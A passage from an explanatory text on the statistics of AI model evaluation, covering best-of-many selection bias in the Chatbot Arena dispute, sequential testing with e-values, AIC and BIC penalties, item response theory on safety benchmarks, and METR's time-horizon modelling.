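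In the running example, the reference model solves 60% of 400 questions, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the developer tested 27 exact copies of it, each on a fresh set of 400 questions, the best copy would on average score almost 65%, which is the new model's score. If all the copies answered the same 400 questions, the best copy's expected gain over 60% would be smaller, because an easy or hard set of questions would affect every copy. With a correlation of 0.47 between copies, the gain would be about 3.6 points.

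The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors for the better of two to 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.25 for the best of 50. Adding questions reduces the gain much faster, because it shrinks the standard error.

An evaluator who knows how many variants the developer tried can raise the threshold to account for them. In a one-sided 5% test against a fixed target, the best of 27 variants must beat the target by 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.64. Alternatively, the developer can test the winner again on new questions and report only that second score, which needs no correction because the choice of winner did not depend on it. Choosing which benchmarks to publish is the same kind of selection, but retesting does not correct for it.

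### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these contests. They found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers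 work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

To measure the advantage, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, privately testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of the same simulation is inconsistent with this, giving a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants.

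Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that larger laboratories submit more models because they build more. It estimated the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the more important argument, that the researchers chose the width of the normal curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. It also objects that the simulation mixed real differences between versions with luck. If a developer tries 20 versions and releases the one that users actually prefer, its score is higher because the model is better, and a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find that version.

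Arena's estimate is about right for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is around six points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 12 or 13 points. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had confidence intervals of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. As Arena pointed out, the 17-point gap between them is well within the noise. But a developer with many private variants can exploit that noise. At that number of votes, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points, enough to pass several rivals on a leaderboard where four models fit into a 17-point gap.

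Arena also argues that the bias fades as the published model collects votes from new users. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release. But if the score also includes votes from the private phase, some of the bias remains. With 2,000 votes from before the variant was chosen and 2,000 from after, half of it remains. Scoring the released model only on votes cast after the choice would remove the bias.

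Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that this answer doesn't address cherry-picking. He asks for a note beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer tried and their scores. Singh and colleagues ask for permanent publication of every score and a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time. Willison's note would be enough for the statistics, because it would let readers discount a score that is the best of 27, which they can't do without knowing how many variants were tried.

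### Checking the results as they arrive

Suppose the evaluator in the running example tests for a difference after 80, 160, 240, 320 and 400 questions, and stops at the first significant result. If the models are equal, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each test reuses the data from the previous ones.

| Equally spaced looks at a 5% test | Chance of at least one false alarm |
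|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If the evaluator never stops looking, the chance eventually reaches 100%. Medical trials usually avoid this by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one. With five looks, a p-value threshold of 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The example's 60–40 split would miss this threshold at the last look, where the new model would need 63 wins.

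### E-values

That remedy depends on keeping to the plan, whereas e-values stay valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Larger e-values are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

In the betting game of Chugg and colleagues, a gambler starts with one dollar, and the gambler's wealth equals the likelihood ratio. Betting on a 60% share of wins multiplies that wealth by 1.2 after each win and by 0.8 after each loss. If the models are equal, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average.

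The same holds for any two fixed hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the average of the likelihood ratio is the sum over all possible results of

(probability under the null) × (probability under the alternative / probability under the null).

The null probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the alternative's probabilities, which is 1. A likelihood ratio between two fixed hypotheses is therefore always an e-value.

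The bound of 1/*k* on misleading evidence, proved in an earlier section for a fixed number of items, also holds when the ratio is checked after every item. No rule for when to quit can make a fair game profitable, so if the gambler goes home as soon as the wealth reaches *k* dollars, the average final wealth is still at most one dollar. If the gambler reaches *k* in a fraction *q* of games, that average is at least *q* × *k*, so *q* is at most 1/*k*. The French mathematician Jean Ville published this result in 1939. An evaluator who checks the ratio after every item and stops when it reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

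Continuous checking still raises the risk of misleading evidence. For the 60% share at *k* = 8 and 100 discordant items, the probability is 1.8% if the evaluator looks once at the end and about 7% if the evaluator looks after every item. It is about 11% if the evaluator looks after every item and sets no limit on the number of items. The 11% figure comes from a formula in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Blume and Choi, 2017). It is slightly below 1/8 because the ratio usually jumps past 8 instead of landing on it.

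The bound also requires the gambler to place each bet before seeing the result. Chugg and colleagues warn that a series of numbers, each a valid e-value for its own sample size, is not automatically safe to stop on, since the evaluator could wait for the largest. Stopping on the best-fitting likelihood ratio is not safe either. If an evaluator recalculates the share that best fits the data after every item and compares it with equality, they are certain to find strong evidence against a true null hypothesis eventually. Blume and Choi show that this risk is limited in practice. If the evaluator waits for the first 10% of the planned data before looking and requires a ratio of 20, the chance of finding misleading evidence in a given direction is at most 5.6%.

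The gambler can learn from the data as long as each bet uses only earlier items. For example, the gambler could bet using (wins so far + 1) / (items so far + 2) as the estimated chance that the new model wins the next item. After 60 wins and 40 losses, in any order, this gambler has $0.91, while one who bet on a 60% share from the start has $7.50. The first gambler has less because they did not know in advance which alternative to test.

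### Falling short and carrying on

An e-value of 7.5 is below 20, so the evaluator cannot reject equality at 5%, but can ask more questions and keep multiplying the e-value, which is not allowed with an ordinary test. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, call this optional continuation. The e-value has to grow by a factor of 2.7 to reach 20. If the new model's true share of discordant items is 60%, that takes about 49 more such items on average, or some 200 questions.

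The same paper compares e-values with the adaptive design, a method from clinical trials that lets researchers change the size of the second stage after seeing the results of the first. One such design multiplies the p-values of the two stages and rejects the null hypothesis if the product is at most about 0.0087. The one-sided p-value for 60 wins is 0.028, so rejecting the null requires a p-value of at most 0.31 in the second stage, which uses new questions. With 49 more discordant items and a true share of 60%, the second stage meets this threshold about 80% of the time. The gambler's wealth reaches 20 within those 49 items about two thirds of the time.

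Brannath and Fischer prove that the two approaches are formally equivalent, since each can be rewritten as the other. An adaptive design suits evaluators who want to use exactly the full 5% error allowance by the end of the second stage and then stop, while an e-value test leaves part of the 5% unused for evaluators who want to be able to continue later.

E-values also loosen the rule that the evaluator must choose the error rate in advance. Hartog and Lei describe the guarantee that still holds. Suppose each false alarm carries a penalty of one divided by the error rate the evaluator claimed, so the penalty is 20 at a claimed 5% and 100 at a claimed 1%. The average penalty is then at most 1, even if the evaluator picks the claimed rate after seeing the e-value. P-values do not have this property in general.

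### What early stopping saves, and what it costs

A test that raises fewer false alarms than its bound allows loses power. In the example, with 100 discordant items and a true share of 60%, an ordinary one-sided 5% test detects the difference 62% of the time. An evaluator who monitors the likelihood ratio and stops when it reaches 20 detects it about 40% of the time. If the models are equal, that evaluator raises a false alarm in only about 2% of evaluations, less than half of the 5% the bound allows.

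The table compares three designs that each detect a 60% share about 80% of the time and keep false alarms to at most about 5%. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, also tracks the likelihood ratio but can stop in favor of either hypothesis. Here it stops when the ratio reaches 16 in favor of the 60% share or 4.75 in favor of equality.

| Design | Average discordant items if the share is 60% | Average if the models are equal | Maximum |
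|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, one look | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| Stop when the ratio reaches 20 | 130 | 215 | 220 |
| Wald's test | 100 | 70 | none |

A test that can stop early only for a difference uses about a sixth fewer items when there is one and about 40% more when there isn't. Most of the savings come from being able to stop when the models look equal. Wald's test saves a third of the items in one case and more than half in the other, although an unlucky evaluation can run past 155 items. The sequential test for an absent capability, described in the previous section, saves a similar share, up to 40%.

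Wald's test stops that early only if the evaluator accepts a 20% chance of missing a real difference. In a safety decision, where a missed difference is the worse error, the evaluator would set the second threshold much higher than 4.75. A threshold of 20 in both directions would limit the chance of each error to 5% and require about 135 items on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) applies the betting argument to measuring one model's score on a benchmark of thousands of questions. The goal is to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this, because its guarantee holds only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar instead use a confidence sequence, a range that the evaluator updates after every answer. With 95% probability,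 the range contains the true score at every update.

To build such a range, the evaluator runs a separate betting game against every possible score. One gambler bets that the score is not 60%, another that it is not 61%, and so on. Whenever a gambler's wealth reaches 20, the evaluator crosses off that score, and the remaining scores form the range. The gambler betting against the true score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the evaluation runs.

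Hsu and Shekhar also try to narrow the range faster by choosing which questions to ask. They use earlier models' answers to the same questions to predict how likely the new model is to get each one right, then ask the questions they expect to be most informative. The range remains valid even if the predictions are bad, because the method corrects them with the new model's actual answers, giving more weight to answers to questions that were less likely to be asked.

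This is also the weakness of the method. If the evaluator almost never asks some question, its answer gets an enormous weight when it comes up. The gamblers must bet cautiously throughout to survive that swing, so the range narrows slowly. Poor predictions slow it further. In experiments on several synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the more elaborate rules. An evaluator who wants to stop early can therefore start with a random order and a confidence sequence, and needs evidence from the benchmark in question before trusting a more elaborate rule.

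The method measures one model, so comparing two requires an extra step. The simplest is to bet on the discordant items, as in the running example. Another option is to compute a separate range for each model and wait until the two stop overlapping. This is valid if each range has a 2.5% error rate, but it ignores the pairing and takes longer.

An evaluator who compares many models and also wants to stop early needs to correct for both. Hartog and Lei show how to do this by averaging e-values. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however the tests depend on each other, because each has an expected value of at most 1 under its own null hypothesis. An e-value version of Holm's procedure, which Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang proposed in earlier work, declares a difference for a pair only if the average e-value is at least 20 in every group of pairs that includes it. With 15 pairs,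 a pair needs an e-value of 300 if the other 14 e-values are 0, since 300 divided by 15 is 20. It needs less if the other pairs have some evidence. The error guarantee holds at every moment for all 15 pairs together.

For a model that is right on 60% of the discordant items, reaching an e-value of 300 takes about 280 discordant items on average, compared with about 150 for an e-value of 20. Correcting a fixed-sample test for 15 comparisons also roughly doubles the number of discordant items it needs, from about 155 to about 315. Hartog and Lei caution that the best e-values may be much less powerful than p-values when the evaluator knows the sample size in advance and can calculate good p-values, so an evaluator who already has all six models' answers to the 1,497 questions has no reason to use e-values.

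## Eight safety benchmarks: penalties for model complexity

Extra parameters cause false alarms much as extra comparisons do. A parameter is a number the evaluator estimates from the data, such as the new model's share of the discordant items. In the running example, one statistical model has no free parameters because it fixes that share at one half, as it would be if the two models were equally capable. A second statistical model estimates the share from the data, so it has one free parameter.

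The second statistical model can never fit worse than the first, because one half is among the values it allows. Its best-fitting value is the observed share, so it fits better unless the split is exactly even. Two equally capable AI models split 100 discordant items exactly 50–50 only 8% of the time. An evaluator who chose whichever statistical model fitted better would therefore report a difference between the two AI models 92% of the time.

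The evaluator could then give the new model a separate share for each subject, and then for each topic, improving the fit each time. With one parameter per item, the fit would be perfect, but like Mayo's trick deck, the statistical model would be useless for predicting the next 400 questions.

### A price for each parameter

The usual measure of the improvement in fit is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with every free parameter at its best-fitting value. For the 60–40 split, this gain is

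2 × (60 ln 1.2 + 40 ln 0.8) = 4.03.

If the two models are equal, the gain in a large evaluation behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, so a useless parameter produces a gain of 1 on average. Two widely used criteria demand more than that. For a statistical model with *r* free parameters, maximum likelihood *L* and *n* observations,

AIC = −2 ln *L* + 2*r*

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *r* ln *n*

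and the evaluator picks the statistical model with the lower value. An extra parameter is therefore worth including if its gain exceeds 2 under AIC, or ln *n* under BIC.

Hirotugu Akaike devised AIC in the early 1970s to find the statistical model that would best predict new data. The maximum likelihood overstates predictive accuracy, because the same data are used to fit the parameters and to measure the fit. Akaike showed that the overstatement is about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. AIC doubles the log-likelihood, so its penalty is 2 per parameter. Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 by asking which model is most probable given the data. A model with a free share spreads its probability over every value from 0 to 1, and as data accumulate, more of those values turn out to be far from the truth. The penalty for that spread grows with the logarithm of *n*.

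In the example, the gain of 4.03 exceeds the AIC penalty of 2, so an evaluator using AIC declares a difference. The BIC penalty is 4.61 if *n* is 100 and 5.99 if *n* is 400. Both are larger than the gain, so an evaluator using BIC declares no difference.

Either value of *n* is defensible. Only the 100 discordant items carry information about the share of wins, which supports using 100. But a statistical model of all 400 questions has a sample size of 400 and gives the same gain of 4.03, because the questions on which the models agree cancel out. Schwarz's derivation ignores terms that stay constant as the data grow, and the two penalties differ by such a constant. Dennis and colleagues note that the number of observations becomes ambiguous when observations depend on one another, and that some criteria use an estimated "effective" number instead. With 61 or 62 wins, the choice of *n* would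 have determined the verdict, so the evaluator should choose *n* before the run.

Each criterion is equivalent to a significance test with its own false-alarm rate. The table gives the rate in large samples, the exact rate for 100 discordant items, and the chance of missing a true 60% share.

| Rule | Gain required | Wins needed out of 100 | False alarms, large samples | False alarms, 100 items | Misses a 60% share |
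|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 58 | 15.7% | 13.3% | 30% |
| 5% test | 3.84 | 60 | 5% | 5.7% | 46% |
| BIC, *n* = 100 | 4.61 | 61 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 54% |
| BIC, *n* = 400 | 5.99 | 63 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 69% |

AIC's rate stays near 15.7% however large the evaluation is, while BIC's falls as *n* grows, reaching 0.24% at *n* = 10,000. A 5% test corresponds to BIC with about 47 observations. Royall's thresholds of 8 and 32 correspond to gains of 4.2 and 6.9 on the same scale.

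A lower false-alarm rate means more missed differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gain, the evaluator needs about 500 questions with AIC, 780 with a 5% test and 1,200 with BIC, if *n* in BIC's penalty counts every question. AIC may therefore suit a developer checking whether a successor is more dangerous, while BIC may suit one about to announce an improvement. Either developer could instead choose a false-alarm rate directly and state it.

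The rates in the table are for a single extra parameter. Suppose the evaluator uses AIC to decide, for each of 14 subjects, whether the new model has an advantage. If the models are equal in every subject, the evaluator will still find at least one advantage about 91% of the time.

### Calibrating the statistic by simulation

The large-sample rates rely on an approximation that can fail. An evaluator can find the null distribution directly instead:

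1. Fit the simpler statistical model to the real results.
2. Use it to generate a large number of artificial sets of results, say 10,000, each the same size as the real one.
3. Fit both statistical models to every artificial set and record the difference in AIC or BIC.
4. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those differences.

In the running example, each artificial set is 100 fair coin tosses, so the simulation gives the same threshold as the exact test, 61 wins. The gain from 61 wins is 4.88, so AIC must favour a difference by at least 2.88, or BIC by at least 0.27 if *n* is 100. The penalty is constant for a given pair of statistical models and a given *n*, so both thresholds lead to the same conclusion, and the choice of criterion doesn't matter once the evaluator has calibrated the statistic.

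Simulation is most useful when a parameter is at the edge of its allowed range, such as a guessing rate of zero, or when there are nearly as many parameters as observations. In these cases, the gain in fit from a useless parameter no longer follows the standard distribution. The method still assumes that the simpler statistical model describes how the results would arise if the null hypothesis were true, so anything important that model omits will also be missing from the simulation.

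Resampling the real results avoids some of these assumptions. Taper and colleagues recommend it for putting an interval around the evidence, which they say is valid even when both statistical models are wrong. The evaluator draws 100 items with replacement from the 100 discordant ones, recalculates the likelihood ratio, and repeats the process. For the 7.5-to-1 ratio in the example, the 95% interval would run from about 370 to 1 in favour of a 60% share to about 6.5 to 1 in favour of equality.

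### When both statistical models are wrong

Dennis and colleagues studied what happens to error rates when neither statistical model is true. They measure how far a statistical model is from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the real process, of the log of the ratio of each observation's probability under the real process to its probability under the statistical model. It is zero only if the two are identical. An evidence function is a statistic that estimates which of two statistical models has the smaller divergence. One example is the log of the likelihood ratio divided by the number of observations.

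Their main example uses coin tosses, but it also applies to discordant items. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the new model wins 75% of these items, the alternative is that it wins 50%, and the true share is 65%. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the null hypothesis is closer to the truth, so rejecting it in favour of the alternative is a mistake.

At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the new model's wins fall too far below 75%. With 100 items, the cut-off is 67 wins. A model with a true share of 65% wins 67 or fewer about 70% of the time, so the evaluator raises a false alarm that often. With 400 items, the cut-off is about 285 wins, or 71%, and the false-alarm rate exceeds 99%. Adding items moves the cut-off closer to 75% and the observed share closer to 65%, so the false-alarm rate approaches 100%.

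Dennis and colleagues derive a general formula. Let *K* be the average log-likelihood ratio per item, in favour of the null hypothesis, that the test expects if that hypothesis is true. Let Δ*K* be the average that the real process produces. The achieved false-alarm rate is then approximately

Φ(√*n* (*K* − Δ*K*) / *σ* − *σ*₀*z* / *σ*),

where *σ* is the real standard deviation of the log ratio, *σ*₀ is the standard deviation under the null hypothesis, and *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. In the example, *K* is 0.131 and Δ*K* is 0.021. The data favour the null hypothesis, but by much less than they would if it were true, and the test treats the shortfall as evidence for the alternative. Whenever *K* exceeds Δ*K*, the rate climbs towards 1. Equivalence tests have the same weakness, because they are ordinary tests with the hypotheses swapped.

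The likelihood ratio avoids this because the evaluator asks only which hypothesis it favours, and by how much. At *k* = 8, the probability of strong evidence for the worse hypothesis is about 23% with 100 items, 16% with 400, 9% with 1,000 and 0.5% with 4,000. The first two figures exceed 12.5%, the limit of 1/*k* derived earlier, because that limit applies only when one of the two hypotheses is true. The worst case is a true share of about 63.1%, where the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Taper and colleagues note that the error rate can then approach 50%, although choosing the "wrong" hypothesis does little harm when neither is better.

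The coin example undermines the comparisons in earlier sections less than it seems to. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the problem disappears if the hypotheses become "at least 75%" and "less than 75%", since one of them must then be true. The paired test likewise compares a share of one half with every other share. Its assumptions can still fail in other ways, for example if results vary more than coin tosses would.

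### Why the penalty has to grow

Evaluators rarely know the parameters in advance, so Dennis and colleagues ask whether differences in AIC or BIC can also serve as evidence functions. They apply the common rule of thumb that a difference of 2 or more counts as strong evidence. With one extra parameter, the difference in AIC is the gain minus 2, so it cannot be lower than −2. An evaluator comparing equality with a free share can therefore get strong evidence for equality only if the split is exactly even. The null distribution of the difference in AIC does not depend on *n*, so the chance of misleading evidence stays at about 4.6% however many items the evaluator adds.

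With BIC, the difference is the gain minus ln *n*, so the whole null distribution shifts towards the simpler statistical model as *n* grows. If the two AI models are equal and *n* is 100, the evaluator gets strong evidence for equality about 89% of the time and misleading evidence about 1% of the time. When *n* is 10,000, these figures are 99.3% and 0.08%.

The difference arises when one statistical model is a special case of the other, or when the two overlap and the best description lies in the overlap. This also holds when both models are wrong. If the two statistical models share no parameter values and one is closer to the truth, the error rates of both criteria fall to zero. For the overlapping cases, Dennis and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Ryuei Nishii, which requires the penalty per parameter to grow more slowly than *n* but faster than log log *n*.

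They recommend that researchers stop using hypothesis tests for inference and be cautious with AIC. This is good advice for very large evaluations, where a test with a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't use the extra data to reduce false alarms. It is less convincing at 400 questions, where BIC would miss a true 60% share more than half the time. They also acknowledge that BIC tends to leave out real effects, and that the error rates of these criteria are usually unknown, whereas a test's rate is known when its assumptions hold.

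AIC is better suited to prediction. In the example, predicting future wins from the observed share is more accurate, on average, than assuming one half only if the true share is above 55% or below 45%. AIC is an attempt to judge from the data whether the true share is that far from one half, which is a different question from whether any difference exists.

### Items that differ in difficulty

The penalties matter most when the statistical model has a parameter for every item. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses such statistical models to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The simplest is the one-parameter version (1PL), also known as the Rasch model:

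log odds of solving an item = ability − difficulty.

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher solves it 73% of the time. When only one of the two models solves an item, the odds that it is the new model are *e* raised to the gap in ability, whatever the item's difficulty. A 60–40 split of these discordant items in the new model's favor corresponds to a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and testing whether the gap is zero is the same as the paired test.

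The two-parameter version (2PL) adds a discrimination for each item, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

log odds of solving an item = discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

Under 2PL, solving a highly discriminating item counts for more. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of capability in evaluations, points out that two models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability estimates. This could even reverse the ranking in the example. If the new model's 60 wins were on items with a discrimination of 0.5 and the reference model's 40 wins were on items with a discrimination of 1, the weighted totals would be 30 and 40. The reference model would receive the higher ability estimate, even though it solved 20 fewer questions.

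Both versions assume that a model with higher ability is more likely to solve every item, which is often untrue of real models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two models differed by only seven correct answers, but one did better on questions about the order of adjectives and the other on logical deduction. Luo and colleagues therefore add a term for how well each model suits each item. They also estimate how much of a model's score comes from doing better when the correct answer is, say, "Yes" or option A. Removing this contribution moved two other models, which were 14 correct answers apart, hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

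Item response theory is most useful when models have answered different questions, because it can place the models on a common scale. The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, discussed in a later section, uses it.

### One parameter or two

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted these statistical models to the results of up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Each AI model answered each question once at temperature 0. The researchers discarded questions that had no valid scores or on which every model scored the same, which left 5,067 questions.

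The 2PL model has one more parameter per item than the 1PL model. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected 1PL on all eight benchmarks, with every p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. AIC was also lower for 2PL on all eight, but BIC was lower for 1PL on seven. The table gives the gain per extra parameter, calculated from the paper's AIC differences.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Extra parameters | Gain per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
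| Health-ORSC | harm that depends on context | 200 | 5.7 |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | 438 | 4.5 |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | 296 | 4.1 |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | 520 | 3.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | 802 | 3.1 |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | 676 | 2.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | 1,318 | 2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 817 | 2.6 |

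If every item discriminated equally, the average gain would be about 1 per parameter. AIC requires a gain of 2 and BIC requires about 5.1, and seven of the eight benchmarks fall between the two. BIC's penalty depends on the disputed *n*. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues follow the usual convention and count the roughly 170 models that answered each benchmark. Counting every answer instead would raise the penalty above 10, and 1PL would then have the lower BIC on all eight. Counting models seems right, because only the models that answered an item provide information about its discrimination.

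The researchers use 2PL. They attribute BIC's result to the large number of extra parameters and note that the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. That spread is weaker evidence of real differences in discrimination than it looks, because noisy estimates would vary widely even if the true values were equal.

The paper's own check shows how noisy the discrimination estimates were. It split the models at random into two halves, fitted 2PL to each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. As with choosing the best of 27 variants, choosing the items with the highest estimates favors those whose estimates are too high by chance. When an item happens to separate the models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

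The remedy is regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values. AIC and BIC instead penalise the number of parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added prior distributions that pull discriminations and difficulties towards typical values. The top items in one half then kept 68% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. If all items discriminated equally, the top items in one half would be no better than average in the other, so this retention is better evidence for 2PL than the AIC result.

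The estimates also helped on models left out of the fitting. On three of the benchmarks, ten questions chosen with 2PL to suit each model predicted its full score with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. The advantage shrank to 4–21% with 25 questions, and with 50, random questions did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Some of the advantage comes from knowing how difficult the questions are, which 1PL also estimates.

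Adding a third parameter, for the chance of passing an item regardless of ability, lowered AIC only on HarmBench. Adding a fourth, for the chance that an able model fails an easy item, never lowered it. On several benchmarks the four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter one. It should fit at least as well, since it includes the three-parameter model as a special case, so the researchers concluded that the fitting procedure had failed.

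Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, question more broadly whether item response methods are reliable for AI benchmarks. These methods were developed for exams with thousands of pupils and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and far fewer models. The models' abilities may also be clustered or skewed rather than normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues used item parameters and abilities from six widely used benchmarks to simulate results under 18,000 conditions, and compared four ways of estimating the parameters. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

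The safety study has relatively few models, at most 192, and they are somewhat clustered, with 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its method assumes normally distributed abilities. Regularisation helps with the small number of models but does not address the clustering. The paired test is safer for comparing two models on the same questions because it needs no item parameters.

### How many abilities

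A single ability may also be too simple a description of a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted 2PL to each benchmark separately, giving each model eight abilities. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain the correlations among the eight. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. They chose three because two did not meet a conventional standard of fit and the third was stronger than random data would produce. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but caution that these names only summarise patterns in the data and still need validation.

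They chose the number of abilities mainly by testing predictions on models left out of the fitting. Adding a second ability improved the log-likelihood of the held-out results by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by only 2,286. They concluded that there are at least two abilities and used three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The names are labels for patterns in the data, which they caution nobody has validated as separate traits.

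The number of abilities in the statistical model affects any claim that a new model is "safer". Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of about −0.7, because a model that refuses more often also refuses more harmless requests. A statistical model with one ability would reduce this trade-off to one number. A new model that refuses everything could then seem safer or less safe depending on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the evaluation.

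### Sharing information between groups

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to the problem of too many parameters. Evaluation results are usually nested, with repeated answers within items, items within subjects and subjects within broader domains. A separate estimate for each subject will be noisy, while a single estimate for all subjects hides real differences between them. A multilevel statistical model estimates how much the subjects vary and pulls each subject's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the subject has few items. If an AI model scores 60% overall and solves all three questions in a small subject, its estimate there will be well below 100%. The priors in the safety study work in a similar way.

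The procedure fits several candidate statistical models and compares them using an information criterion, typically WAIC. For each data point, WAIC takes the logarithm of the point's average probability over the plausible parameter values, then subtracts a penalty based on how much the log-probability varies across those values. The total penalty estimates the effective number of parameters, so a parameter that the multilevel structure holds close to the average counts as only a fraction of a parameter.

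UK AISI's summary, *HiBayES*, gives an example from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. Four AI models attempted tasks of varying difficulty with different amounts of reasoning. The researchers compared three statistical models: a null model, a binomial model that included the effect of reasoning, and a beta-binomial model that also let the success rate vary from task to task. The beta-binomial model had the best WAIC. The AI models tended to solve a task either always or never. The binomial model would treat ten attempts at such a task as ten independent pieces of evidence, although they provide little more information than one, and would make the results look too certain.

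UK AISI found similar differences with HiBayES and with ordinary t-tests in a simple comparison of two models, so the advantages of HiBayES are mainly in small or complicated evaluations. Luettgau and colleagues say that a single multilevel fit removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons. The fit pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which reduces false alarms but does not guarantee a family-wise error rate of 5%. An evaluator would have to check that rate by simulation.

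WAIC also has the weakness that Dennis and colleagues found in AIC. They group AIC with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from all the others, and WAIC approximates this method in large samples. An evaluator can use WAIC to choose between a binomial and a beta-binomial statistical model, but should use the estimated gap and its interval to judge whether two AI models differ.

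### An assumption worth 20%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve resembles an item response model that uses human working time as the measure of difficulty.

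METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) examines how much the results depend on choices in this analysis. METR had recently corrected a mistake in how it applied the regularisation penalty. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

A small error in the curve could have this effect. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length lowers the log odds of success by 0.6. The curve crosses 50% at about five hours. If too strong a penalty flattens the curve so that each doubling lowers the log odds by only 0.53, the curve crosses 50% at a little over six hours. Correcting that error would shorten the horizon by about 20%. For a weaker model whose 50% point lies in the middle of the tested range, flattening the curve barely moves the crossing point.

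Errors of this kind do not cancel when an evaluator compares a new model with its predecessor, unlike question difficulty in the paired test. The mistake lengthened the newer models' horizons more, which exaggerated the improvement. The usual confidence intervals would not reveal it, because they are calculated as if the analysis were correct.

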